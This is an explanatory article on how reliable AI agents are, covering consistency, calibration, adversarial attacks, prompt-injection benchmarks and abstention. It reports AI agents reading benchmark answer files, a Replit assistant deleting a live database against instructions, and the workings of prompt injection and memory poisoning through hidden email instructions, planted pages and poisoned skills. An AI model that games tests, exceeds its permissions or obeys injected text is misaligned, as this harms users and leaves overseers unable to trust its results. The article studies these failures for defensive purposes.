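Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but it started so low that most models' confidence still gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong. Discrimination was more useful on GAIA, but it hadn't improved over time and was worse in some of the newest models.

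Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was getting money wrong, such as charging or refunding an incorrect amount.

Two OpenAI models released four months apart show how uneven progress can be. The figures come from Princeton University's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
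|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Runs without a violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Accuracy rose by 19 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and outcome consistency hardly changed, but the sample is very small. The two accuracies match 47 and 62 successes out of 78, which suggests three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than the five the paper describes. If so, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the difference in consistency comes from a single task. The apparent rise in violations would be just one more run with a violation.

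GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA's open-ended questions than on τ-bench. Princeton University's *Agent* page lists its overall consistency scores as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used are a small sample of what people ask agents to do. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and passes back the results, and changing it can greatly change the outcome. On Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard from the same group, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on a different benchmark with a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, although corrections to the grading contributed to that improvement.

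The safety results depend on GPT-4o, which checked the records of each run for rule violations and rated their severity. It may have missed violations or flagged ones that did not occur. Switching off randomness may also have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could access the correct answers to GAIA. A file in the agent's working folder contained them, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. File names also revealed that the benchmark was GAIA. The researchers closed all three loopholes, which is another reason to prefer the final figures to the preprint's.

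The comparison between accuracy and reliability is harder to interpret than it looks because the two scales have no common unit. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and was already close to its maximum for most agents, so it had little room to rise. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that is right 79.5% of the time and always reports 79.5% confidence would score 1 − 0.795 × 0.205 = 0.837, even though its confidence wouldn't help identify errors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, only slightly higher. The individual measures are therefore more informative than the overall score, and the finding of low outcome consistency is more reliable than the exact gap between the two trends.

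### Newer and more capable models

Princeton University's tracker still lists only the 15 models in the paper, so it has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The studies that cover later models are less thorough, and several come from companies that have products to sell.

In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, Toloka, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, tested 18 models five times on each of a set of routine business tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, succeeded in all five runs on 52% of tasks. Toloka's later comparison, *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, found that the newer GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on both single and repeated runs. Toloka matched every setting it could see but tested the models at different times, so changes on OpenAI's servers could explain part of the drop. Still, upgrading an agent to the newest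 model may not make it more dependable.

Customer reports can give a different impression. Anthropic's launch page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.7*, quotes a manager at the software company Notion who describes a "reliability jump" and a third as many tool errors. The quotation is advertising, but it could be true even though the Princeton researchers found Opus 4.7 no more reliable than its predecessors on GAIA. Fewer tool errors in one product don't imply consistent answers to open-ended questions.

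Rabanser and colleagues argue that this research will still be needed as models improve, because two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. They accept that it would be unnecessary for an agent that always succeeds, since that agent is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting 100% confidence.

Under the consistency formula, the objection works only for agents that are nearly perfect. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but the minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. A separate consistency score therefore adds little for tasks that agents almost always complete, although accuracy could still fall when someone rewords the request.

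Agents are far from that level on long professional tasks. The top model passed 45.9% of the 122 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. These pass rates don't measure reliability, since an agent that passes 43% of tasks could have an outcome consistency almost anywhere between 0.02 and 1. The researchers' reply is convincing for this kind of work.

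### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks are harder partly because more steps can go wrong. If a task requires n independent steps to all succeed, each with probability p, the chance of completing it is pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would complete a 20-step task 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To complete the 20-step task 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% on each step.

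This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and correct its errors. Suppose it makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors. The rate of uncorrected errors is then e(1 − r). If e is 1% and r is 80%, this rate is 0.2%, and a run of 20 steps succeeds 96% of the time.

The retries in the Princeton fault test had a similar effect. If one call in five had failed permanently, an agent would have got through 20 calls without a fault only about 1% of the time. With three retries for each failed call, the figure is 65%. Since accuracy barely fell in that test, the agents probably also worked around most of the faults that reached them.

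Timeouts are easy to recover from because the agent receives an error message and can usually try again. A refund of the wrong amount looks much like a correct one, so the agent may never notice it. Some mistakes can't be undone even if the agent notices them immediately. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to.

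Retrying a failed task helps only if the second attempt has a real chance of going better. An agent that misunderstood "Friday AM" will probably misunderstand it again, and a backup agent that runs on the same model might too.

People can catch mistakes that an agent doesn't notice. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because programmers review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but it would be unacceptable if it issued refunds with nobody checking.

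The simple calculation can also be too optimistic, because one error can make the next more likely. An agent that saves a wrong date in its notes will base later steps on it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became argumentative and declared feelings for users during long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length.

More capable models may be especially prone to failure on long tasks. TinyFish's *The non-determinism budget*, a company newsletter, describes an April 2026 study with 396 tasks and more than 23,000 runs, in which model rankings for capability and reliability diverged as tasks got longer. The most capable models had the highest rates of "meltdown", up to 19%, because they attempted more ambitious plans. This is a second-hand account, but if the finding holds up, the model that scores best on short tasks could be the wrong choice for a long, unsupervised one.

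## Deliberate attacks

The Princeton researchers injected their tool faults at random. An attacker chooses the fault, the moment and the victim, so average performance under random faults doesn't predict performance under attack. Suppose an insurer's AI system checks photographs of damaged cars and accepts one fake in 1,000. If fakes arrived at random, the insurer would lose very little. But a fraudster who finds a fake that works will keep sending it, and the system will keep accepting it. In the notation of distribution shift, the attacker chooses Q, the mix of cases the system receives, to maximize the error R_Q.

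### Adversarial training and certified robustness

Researchers worked out much of the theory of deliberate attacks by studying image classifiers between 2013 and 2019. They found that they could make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that simple algorithms that needed little compute found such changes far more effectively than any human could, and that researchers regularly broke newly published defences with variants of known attacks.

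Tiny changes to an input can be enough to fool a model because their effects add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 4,096 pixels by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.03. If an attacker chooses the directions so that every change moves the total the same way, it moves by about 2.05, or 64 times as far. A model can therefore work well on inputs with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of each change.

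Adversarial training, the main defence from this period, trains the model on the most damaging version of each example. Developers look for the model f that achieves

min over f of { average over cases from P of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ] }

where δ is the attacker's change to the input x, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size allowed. The inner part searches for the change that hurts the model most. The outer part adjusts the model to make the average of those worst losses as small as possible. If ε is zero, this is ordinary training.

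Nobody can calculate exactly which small change to an image would most increase a large model's error, so developers train the model on the worst change their search finds. An attacker with a better search may find a worse one. Adversarial training also takes more computing time than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

Another difficulty is that language has no good equivalent of ε. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Developers therefore often train on collections of known attacks, which may be less varied than they look. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large set of successful attacks may be a single attack repeated.

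Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. A certificate for an input x guarantees that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than some radius r, including changes nobody has thought of. Randomized smoothing, for example, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If at least a share p of noisy copies would get that answer, the radius is

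r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16. In practice the software estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

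The certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, but the answer may be wrong. A classifier that mistakes a lorry for the sky can have a certificate for that mistake. The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than r or changes of another kind, such as rotating the picture. It offers little protection against someone who can write an entire email for an AI agent to read.

### Where attackers get in

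In data poisoning, an attacker plants false examples in a model's training data. This may lower the model's overall accuracy, or it may train the model to behave wrongly only when a particular trigger appears. Ordinary accuracy tests will probably miss the second effect. *Robust AI*, a chapter of the MLSysBook textbook, lists anomaly detection, data cleaning and more robust training methods as defences.

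After an AI system is released, users can attack it through what they type. Nasr and colleagues call a user's attempt to get around the model designer's intentions a "jailbreak". They use "prompt injection" for an outsider's attempt to turn the system against the intentions of its user, who is often the victim.

Prompt injection matters most for agents because they read so much that other people wrote. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on tests of the model, gives the example of an agent asked to summarize an email. The email contains hidden instructions to send out the company's recent internal communications. The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and nothing in the model strictly separates instructions from information. An attacker doesn't need to pick a target, because one planted web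 page can compromise any agent that reads it.

Some assistants also store notes between conversations, which makes the attack last longer. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia warns that an assistant may recall a planted instruction weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. He says that so far mainly researchers have demonstrated the technique.

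Attackers can also hide instructions in the add-ons that agents load. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security analyzed 542,207 open-source components. Of the "agent skills" that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tools, and none ran code during installation. A scanner that checks only for install-time code would have missed them all. These figures cover only flagged skills, so they don't show how common such attacks are overall, and Ox has a commercial interest in the problem.

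Public testing tools have not caught up with this change. The robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues examined offer more limited support for large language models.

### What happens after 100 attempts

Developers usually report the share of attacks that succeed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, for instance, gives a rate of 1% against an attacker who adapts and combines known techniques. That sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

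1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% in 300. To keep the risk over 100 attempts down to 5%, a developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%.

Real attempts are not independent. At one extreme, suppose that 1% of an agent's tasks are always vulnerable and the rest never are. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds is also only 1%, because the attempts either all succeed or all fail. This is the same difference as between agents A and B, seen from the attacker's side.

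Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fall between the extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The gap between the actual and expected rates widens with more attempts, which could be because some targets were much harder than others or because later attacks resembled ones that had already failed.

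Outside a test, an attacker's attempts may not be independent of each other. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, and one whom the defenders block after the fifth attempt does worse.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic's July system card compares models from several companies on a benchmark of hidden instructions. Gray Swan, a security firm, built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. Participants in a competition tried to make agents do irreversible harm in 28 scenarios, such as leaking private data or making unintended payments. The final test uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on many models.

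| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | about 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | about 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | about 38% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic ran this comparison and has an interest in the result. It tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it reached its competitors' models through their public services and couldn't say whether those had safeguards.

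The attacks in this benchmark are also fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model may do well against known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones. For the browser test, attackers developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All models had extended reasoning switched on.

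| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards | Fable 5.1 alone | Fable 5.1 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
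| Web browser | 10 | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the stronger Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded against Opus 5 over 90% of the time, compared with under 3% for the weaker version. A low success rate therefore depends on the strength of the attacker as much as on the model.

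Anthropic considers the stronger test far harsher than real life, because a real attacker doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent and may be caught after repeated attempts. That is a good reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast. But an attacker can practise privately on their own account before trying a real target, and even with safeguards on, the stronger Shade got through at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

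Opus 5's failures in the screen test were clustered. It failed five times in 2,800 attempts, and all five failures came from one of the 14 scenarios. Independent failures at that rate would have affected about four scenarios.

A low attack success rate in one setting doesn't mean a low rate in another. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts when the model was coding. But when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

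Part of the September coding result comes from a filter designed for a different danger, cybersecurity misuse. When a request triggers the filter, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is easier to deceive. In the earlier Shade test, this happened to 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the filter may have removed the most dangerous attacks from that group.

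The same switch probably explains why Opus 5 looks worse in September than in July, when Anthropic reported 0.56% on what appears to be the same test. The July figure did not include these switches, and in September 57% of Opus 5's requests went to the older model. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no requests switched, stayed at about 0.3%.

The zeros in the browser test are harder to interpret. Opus 5 had also scored zero across 129 scenarios in July, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The improvement is real, since the attack success rate without safeguards in July's browser test was 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5. But zero successes in 110 scenarios are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% of scenarios, even if real attacks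 resemble the tested ones. The attackers had also developed these attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would withstand an attacker who had practised on them.

Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September figures do not describe its newest model.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

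Since some attacks will probably get through, it makes sense to limit the harm a deceived agent can do. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when an agent can both see private data and take actions. If an agent can summarize an inbox but can't send anything, an attack may make the summary misleading, but it can't make the agent email the contents to a stranger.

Suppose the airline from the previous section lets its agent issue refunds of up to $300, and only to the card that paid for the ticket. A hidden instruction to send $5,000 to another account will fail even if the agent tries to follow it, because ordinary software enforces both limits. But if 8% of the airline's 1,000 daily refunds are larger or have to go to a different card, staff must handle 80 cases a day that the agent could have settled.

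Another approach is to separate trusted text, such as the user's request, from untrusted text, such as a web page. PYMNTS describes two versions from Microsoft. Spotlighting isolates untrusted input by marking it, but still depends on the model treating the marked text as untrusted. FIDES uses information-flow control, which generally means that software labels each piece of data by its source, applies that label to anything derived from it, and checks the labels before allowing an action. For example, a rule might prevent an agent that has read a stranger's web page from sending out private files. The rule holds however persuasive the page is, as long as the labels are correct and the rules cover every way the data could be sent out.

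People often want an agent to act on what a stranger wrote, so rules against doing so can interfere with legitimate tasks. Paying an invoice, for example, means taking the amount and the account number from somebody else's document. A strict rule blocks the payment or sends it to a person, and loosening the rule lets in some of the attacks it was meant to stop.

Filters don't require such firm restrictions, but they make mistakes. Anthropic's probes inspect the results an agent gets from its tools. In some products, an attack also has to get past a separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions. If each filter stops 90% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% will get through. If the same disguises work on both, as many as 10% could get through.

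False alarms are a problem too, because attacks are rare in most people's work. Suppose one in 1,000 pages that an agent reads contains an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless pages. By the alarm formula from the sepsis example, only about 8% of its alerts will be correct. If each alert stops the agent, users may be tempted to switch the filter off to avoid the needless interruptions.

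### Attacks on the user's judgement

An attacker may only need the agent to give a person bad advice, which the agent can do without doing anything forbidden. Rob O'Connor, a security executive at the technology company Insight, warns in IT Pro's article that poisoned memories could influence purchasing recommendations and risk assessments long after the original attack. He gives no data on how often people would follow the advice. Narrowing the agent's permissions offers little protection here, because the person who takes the harmful action is authorized to take it.

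The same weakness affects approval requests. Many agents ask the user before making a payment or deleting a file. If a deceived agent writes the request itself, it may describe a payment to the attacker as an overdue bill, with a convincing explanation. In a safer design, ordinary software displays the actual recipient and amount, though the user still has to notice that they are wrong.

To measure an attack that makes wrong answers more persuasive, researchers would have to count how many wrong answers people accept, as well as how many the system gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and that users normally accept 30 of the wrong ones. An attacker who adds persuasive explanations to the wrong answers might raise that to 60. The harm would double, but an accuracy test would not detect the attack, because the assistant would still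 be right 90% of the time.

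## Recognising a likely error before acting on it

An assistant that is right 90% of the time would be much safer if its users knew which answers to doubt. No method finds every error in advance, but warning signs can appear before anyone acts on an answer. The system's confidence may be low, the input may look unlike the training data, or the mix of incoming cases may be changing.

### Confidence thresholds

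The simplest safeguard is a confidence threshold. The system answers when its confidence is above a cut-off and abstains when it is below. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive the best cut-off from the cost of a mistake. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the system is right with probability c, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ on average, which is more than zero when

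c > λ / (1 + λ)

If a mistake loses as many points as a correct answer gains, the cut-off is 50%. If it loses nine times as many, the cut-off is 90%. The formula assumes that abstaining carries no penalty, which is rarely true. If a correct answer gains 1 point, a mistake loses 9 and passing the case to a doctor loses 1, the cut-off drops to 80%.

The rule needs good calibration, because a system that reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time will clear a 90% cut-off when it shouldn't. It also needs good discrimination. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and its operator always sends the 150 least confident answers to a person. The table uses invented numbers to show the results before and after a distribution shift that doubles the errors and leaves confidence unrelated to accuracy.

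| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 100 | 200 |
| Errors among the 150 set aside | 60 | about 30 |
| Errors among the other 850 | 40 | about 170 |
| Error rate without abstention | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate among the other 850 | 4.7% | 20% |

Before the shift, abstention cuts the error rate by more than half. Afterwards, the 150 cases that staff review are in effect a random sample containing only 15% of the errors, so abstention doesn't lower the error rate at all, though the staff still review as many cases. The safeguard weakens when it is most needed. Even if it lost only some of its ability to pick out errors, and the review still caught 75 of the 200, 14.7% of the remaining answers would be wrong, which is a higher rate than with no safeguard before the shift.

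*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) uses "selective risk" for the share of attempted answers that are wrong and "coverage" for the share of questions the system attempts. A buyer needs both figures, since a system can have a low selective risk by refusing every difficult question.

A confidence threshold that works in one domain may fail in another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) covers four language models that recommended products and rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. On a film catalogue, 0.6% to 2.7% of their recommendations were not in the catalogue, and the models were underconfident. On a toy catalogue, 49% to 61% were not in the catalogue and the same models were overconfident, so a threshold tuned on films would have given little protection against these errors.

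### Unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a detector that catches unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph of a cat among the chest scans, by comparing each new input with the training data. One common design takes the list of numbers the model uses internally to represent the new image and measures its distance from the lists for the nearest training images. It raises an alarm if that distance is greater than for 99% of ordinary scans, so about 1% of ordinary scans cause false alarms. Engineers can also train several models separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

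An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to an error. A scan from a new machine may look odd and still get the right diagnosis. Errors on familiar-looking inputs are more dangerous. Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs can help with covariate shift, but they miss almost all concept drift, such as a rise in house prices, because the inputs still look familiar.

An alarm also leaves the operator to work out the cause. Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, points out that a fall in a device's confidence could come from a noisy sensor, an unfamiliar input, malicious software, corrupted hardware or overheating. Switching to a spare sensor would fix only a noisy sensor, and the wrong response can make the original failure worse. Darvishi proposes combining readings from the sensor, model, processor and power supply to estimate the most likely cause and how uncertain that estimate is.

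### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose the developers of the plant-identification app take 99 photographs that they kept out of training and whose species they know. They score each photograph as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct species, so a high score means the model did badly. They then sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as a cut-off, q. For a new photograph x, the app lists every species y that would score no higher than q:

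C(x) = { y : 1 − p(y|x) ≤ q }

With n calibration photographs and an allowed miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

If q is 0.85, the app lists every species with a probability of at least 15%. A photograph rated 92% oak produces "oak". One rated 55% oak, 30% beech and 10% hornbeam produces "oak or beech". The length of the list is a useful warning, and an operator could send any photograph with more than one candidate to a botanist.

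The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 99 calibration photographs and the new one were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list contains the right species. The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, but a poor model produces long lists.

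However, the 90% is an average, and the rate can vary widely between types of case. Suppose 90% of the calibration photographs show trees in leaf and 10% show bare trees, and the app's lists contain the right species for 95% of the trees in leaf but only 45% of the bare ones. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. In January, 80% of the new photographs show bare trees, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration photographs. The rate falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 45% = 55%, while the app still advertises 90%.

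Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured a similar failure in small open language models. Moon had the models judge whether their own answers were correct, adjusted those judgements using questions with known answers, and accepted an answer only if its adjusted probability of being correct exceeded a threshold. Like conformal prediction, this method relies on calibration data that resemble the cases in use. When the calibration data came from the same mix of questions as the test, the method did clearly better at a 50% threshold than the models' own decisions about whether to answer, but its advantage at 75% was uncertain. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse than the models' own decisions at 75%.

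Weighted conformal prediction is one proposed correction for covariate shift. It gives each calibration case the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

where P is the old mix of inputs and Q the new one. In the plant example, a bare tree gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 and a leafy one gets 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22. The developers then choose q so that the calibration photographs at or below it carry about 90% of the total weight, not 90% of the photographs. This produces longer lists, which should again contain the right species about 90% of the time.

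The correction has drawbacks besides the longer lists. About ten photographs of bare trees now carry 80% of the weight, so q depends heavily on them. The developers also have to know or estimate the new mix, and reweighting can't help with a kind of image that the calibration set lacked. If the correct answers have changed, as with house prices, reweighting old cases won't fix the problem.

### Monitoring for drift

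Operators therefore have to keep checking a system after they deploy it. They can compare this week's inputs with last month's, or count how often the system abstains or raises an alert. Both checks are quick, but neither can show that accuracy has changed. For example, the jump in sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived could not, on its own, show that the system's accuracy had changed.

Measuring accuracy directly takes longer because somebody has to find the right answers. Suppose staff check 100 random answers a week from a system that is normally wrong 5% of the time, and investigate if they find ten or more errors. Chance alone will produce a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the staff have a 55% chance of noticing in any one week and about a 91% chance within three weeks. Over those three weeks, a system that answers 1,000 questions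 a week would give about 300 wrong answers.

Smaller changes can go unnoticed for months. If the staff find nine errors every week, they never reach ten. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test deals with this by carrying the excess forward:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + errors in week t − 7)

If there are nine errors every week, the total grows by 2 each week, so an alarm set to go off above 5 would do so in the third week. In an ordinary week with five errors, the total shrinks or stays at zero.

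Some systems can check themselves much faster. Thomas and Calvanese Strinati (2026), in *Resilience Characterization of AI-Native Wireless Receivers via Persistent Homology*, simulated a radio receiver that uses a neural network to decode signals and keeps retraining as it runs. Their monitor combines signs of instability in that retraining with changes in the radio channel. At one of three speeds of environmental change, it warned one symbol (a very short unit of transmission) earlier than two standard monitors, on average over ten changes. When a warning triggered a burst of retraining, bit errors fell by 80% within 200 symbols, compared with a receiver that never adapted. Most of that reduction comes from the retraining, since the warning came only one symbol earlier.

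The receiver can also constantly check its output against correct answers, because a quarter of its signal channels carry known values. In a hospital, the diagnosis needed to check a sepsis model's prediction may take days, and doctors may dispute it.

### Whether language models abstain

Language models can abstain in plain words, by saying they don't know or asking for missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers created other unanswerable questions by deleting necessary facts from maths problems.

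Most models were good at abstaining when nobody knows the answer to a question, but bad at it when the question had missing information or false assumptions. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in maths and science. They often made up the missing facts and gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy on answerable problems but generally reduced abstention further.

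The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes, so it is weak evidence about reasoning training in general. An AI judge decided which responses counted as abstentions, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people checked. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The effect has a plausible explanation, though. Reasoning training usually rewards a model for a correct final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe how this makes models overconfident in wrong answers, and argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration can conflict. Their method trains the two separately, and it improved calibration while matching a standard method's accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports gains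 in both, again in maths and coding. The damage therefore looks avoidable, at least where software can check the answers.

Models may also have information about their own errors that they don't use. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still fail to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, closely tracked its error rate across groups of questions. Without instructions, the model tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39%. That threshold is very low and suits only tasks where mistakes do little harm.

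The confidence a model states in words is less dependable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. It also found that reasoning models gave finer-grained estimates, which complicates the case against reasoning training. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

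Wang and colleagues tested whether models act on the confidence they state. They told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, up to 100, and the models still answered almost every question. The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and counted an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above λ / (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, this improved all ten models' scores at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

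Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. This conclusion is only partly convincing for this exam, because all ten scores were still below zero, and a program that refused every question would have scored higher. The models' stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 47 to 85 percentage points, and no threshold rule can make up for errors that large.

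### The case that scoring rules reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the most discussed explanation for this guessing. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. The paper attributes hallucinations both to how models first learn from text and to how developers later test them.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns. The researchers prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is also at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training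 data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a model with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who use these scores to choose between models will tend to pick the ones that guess.

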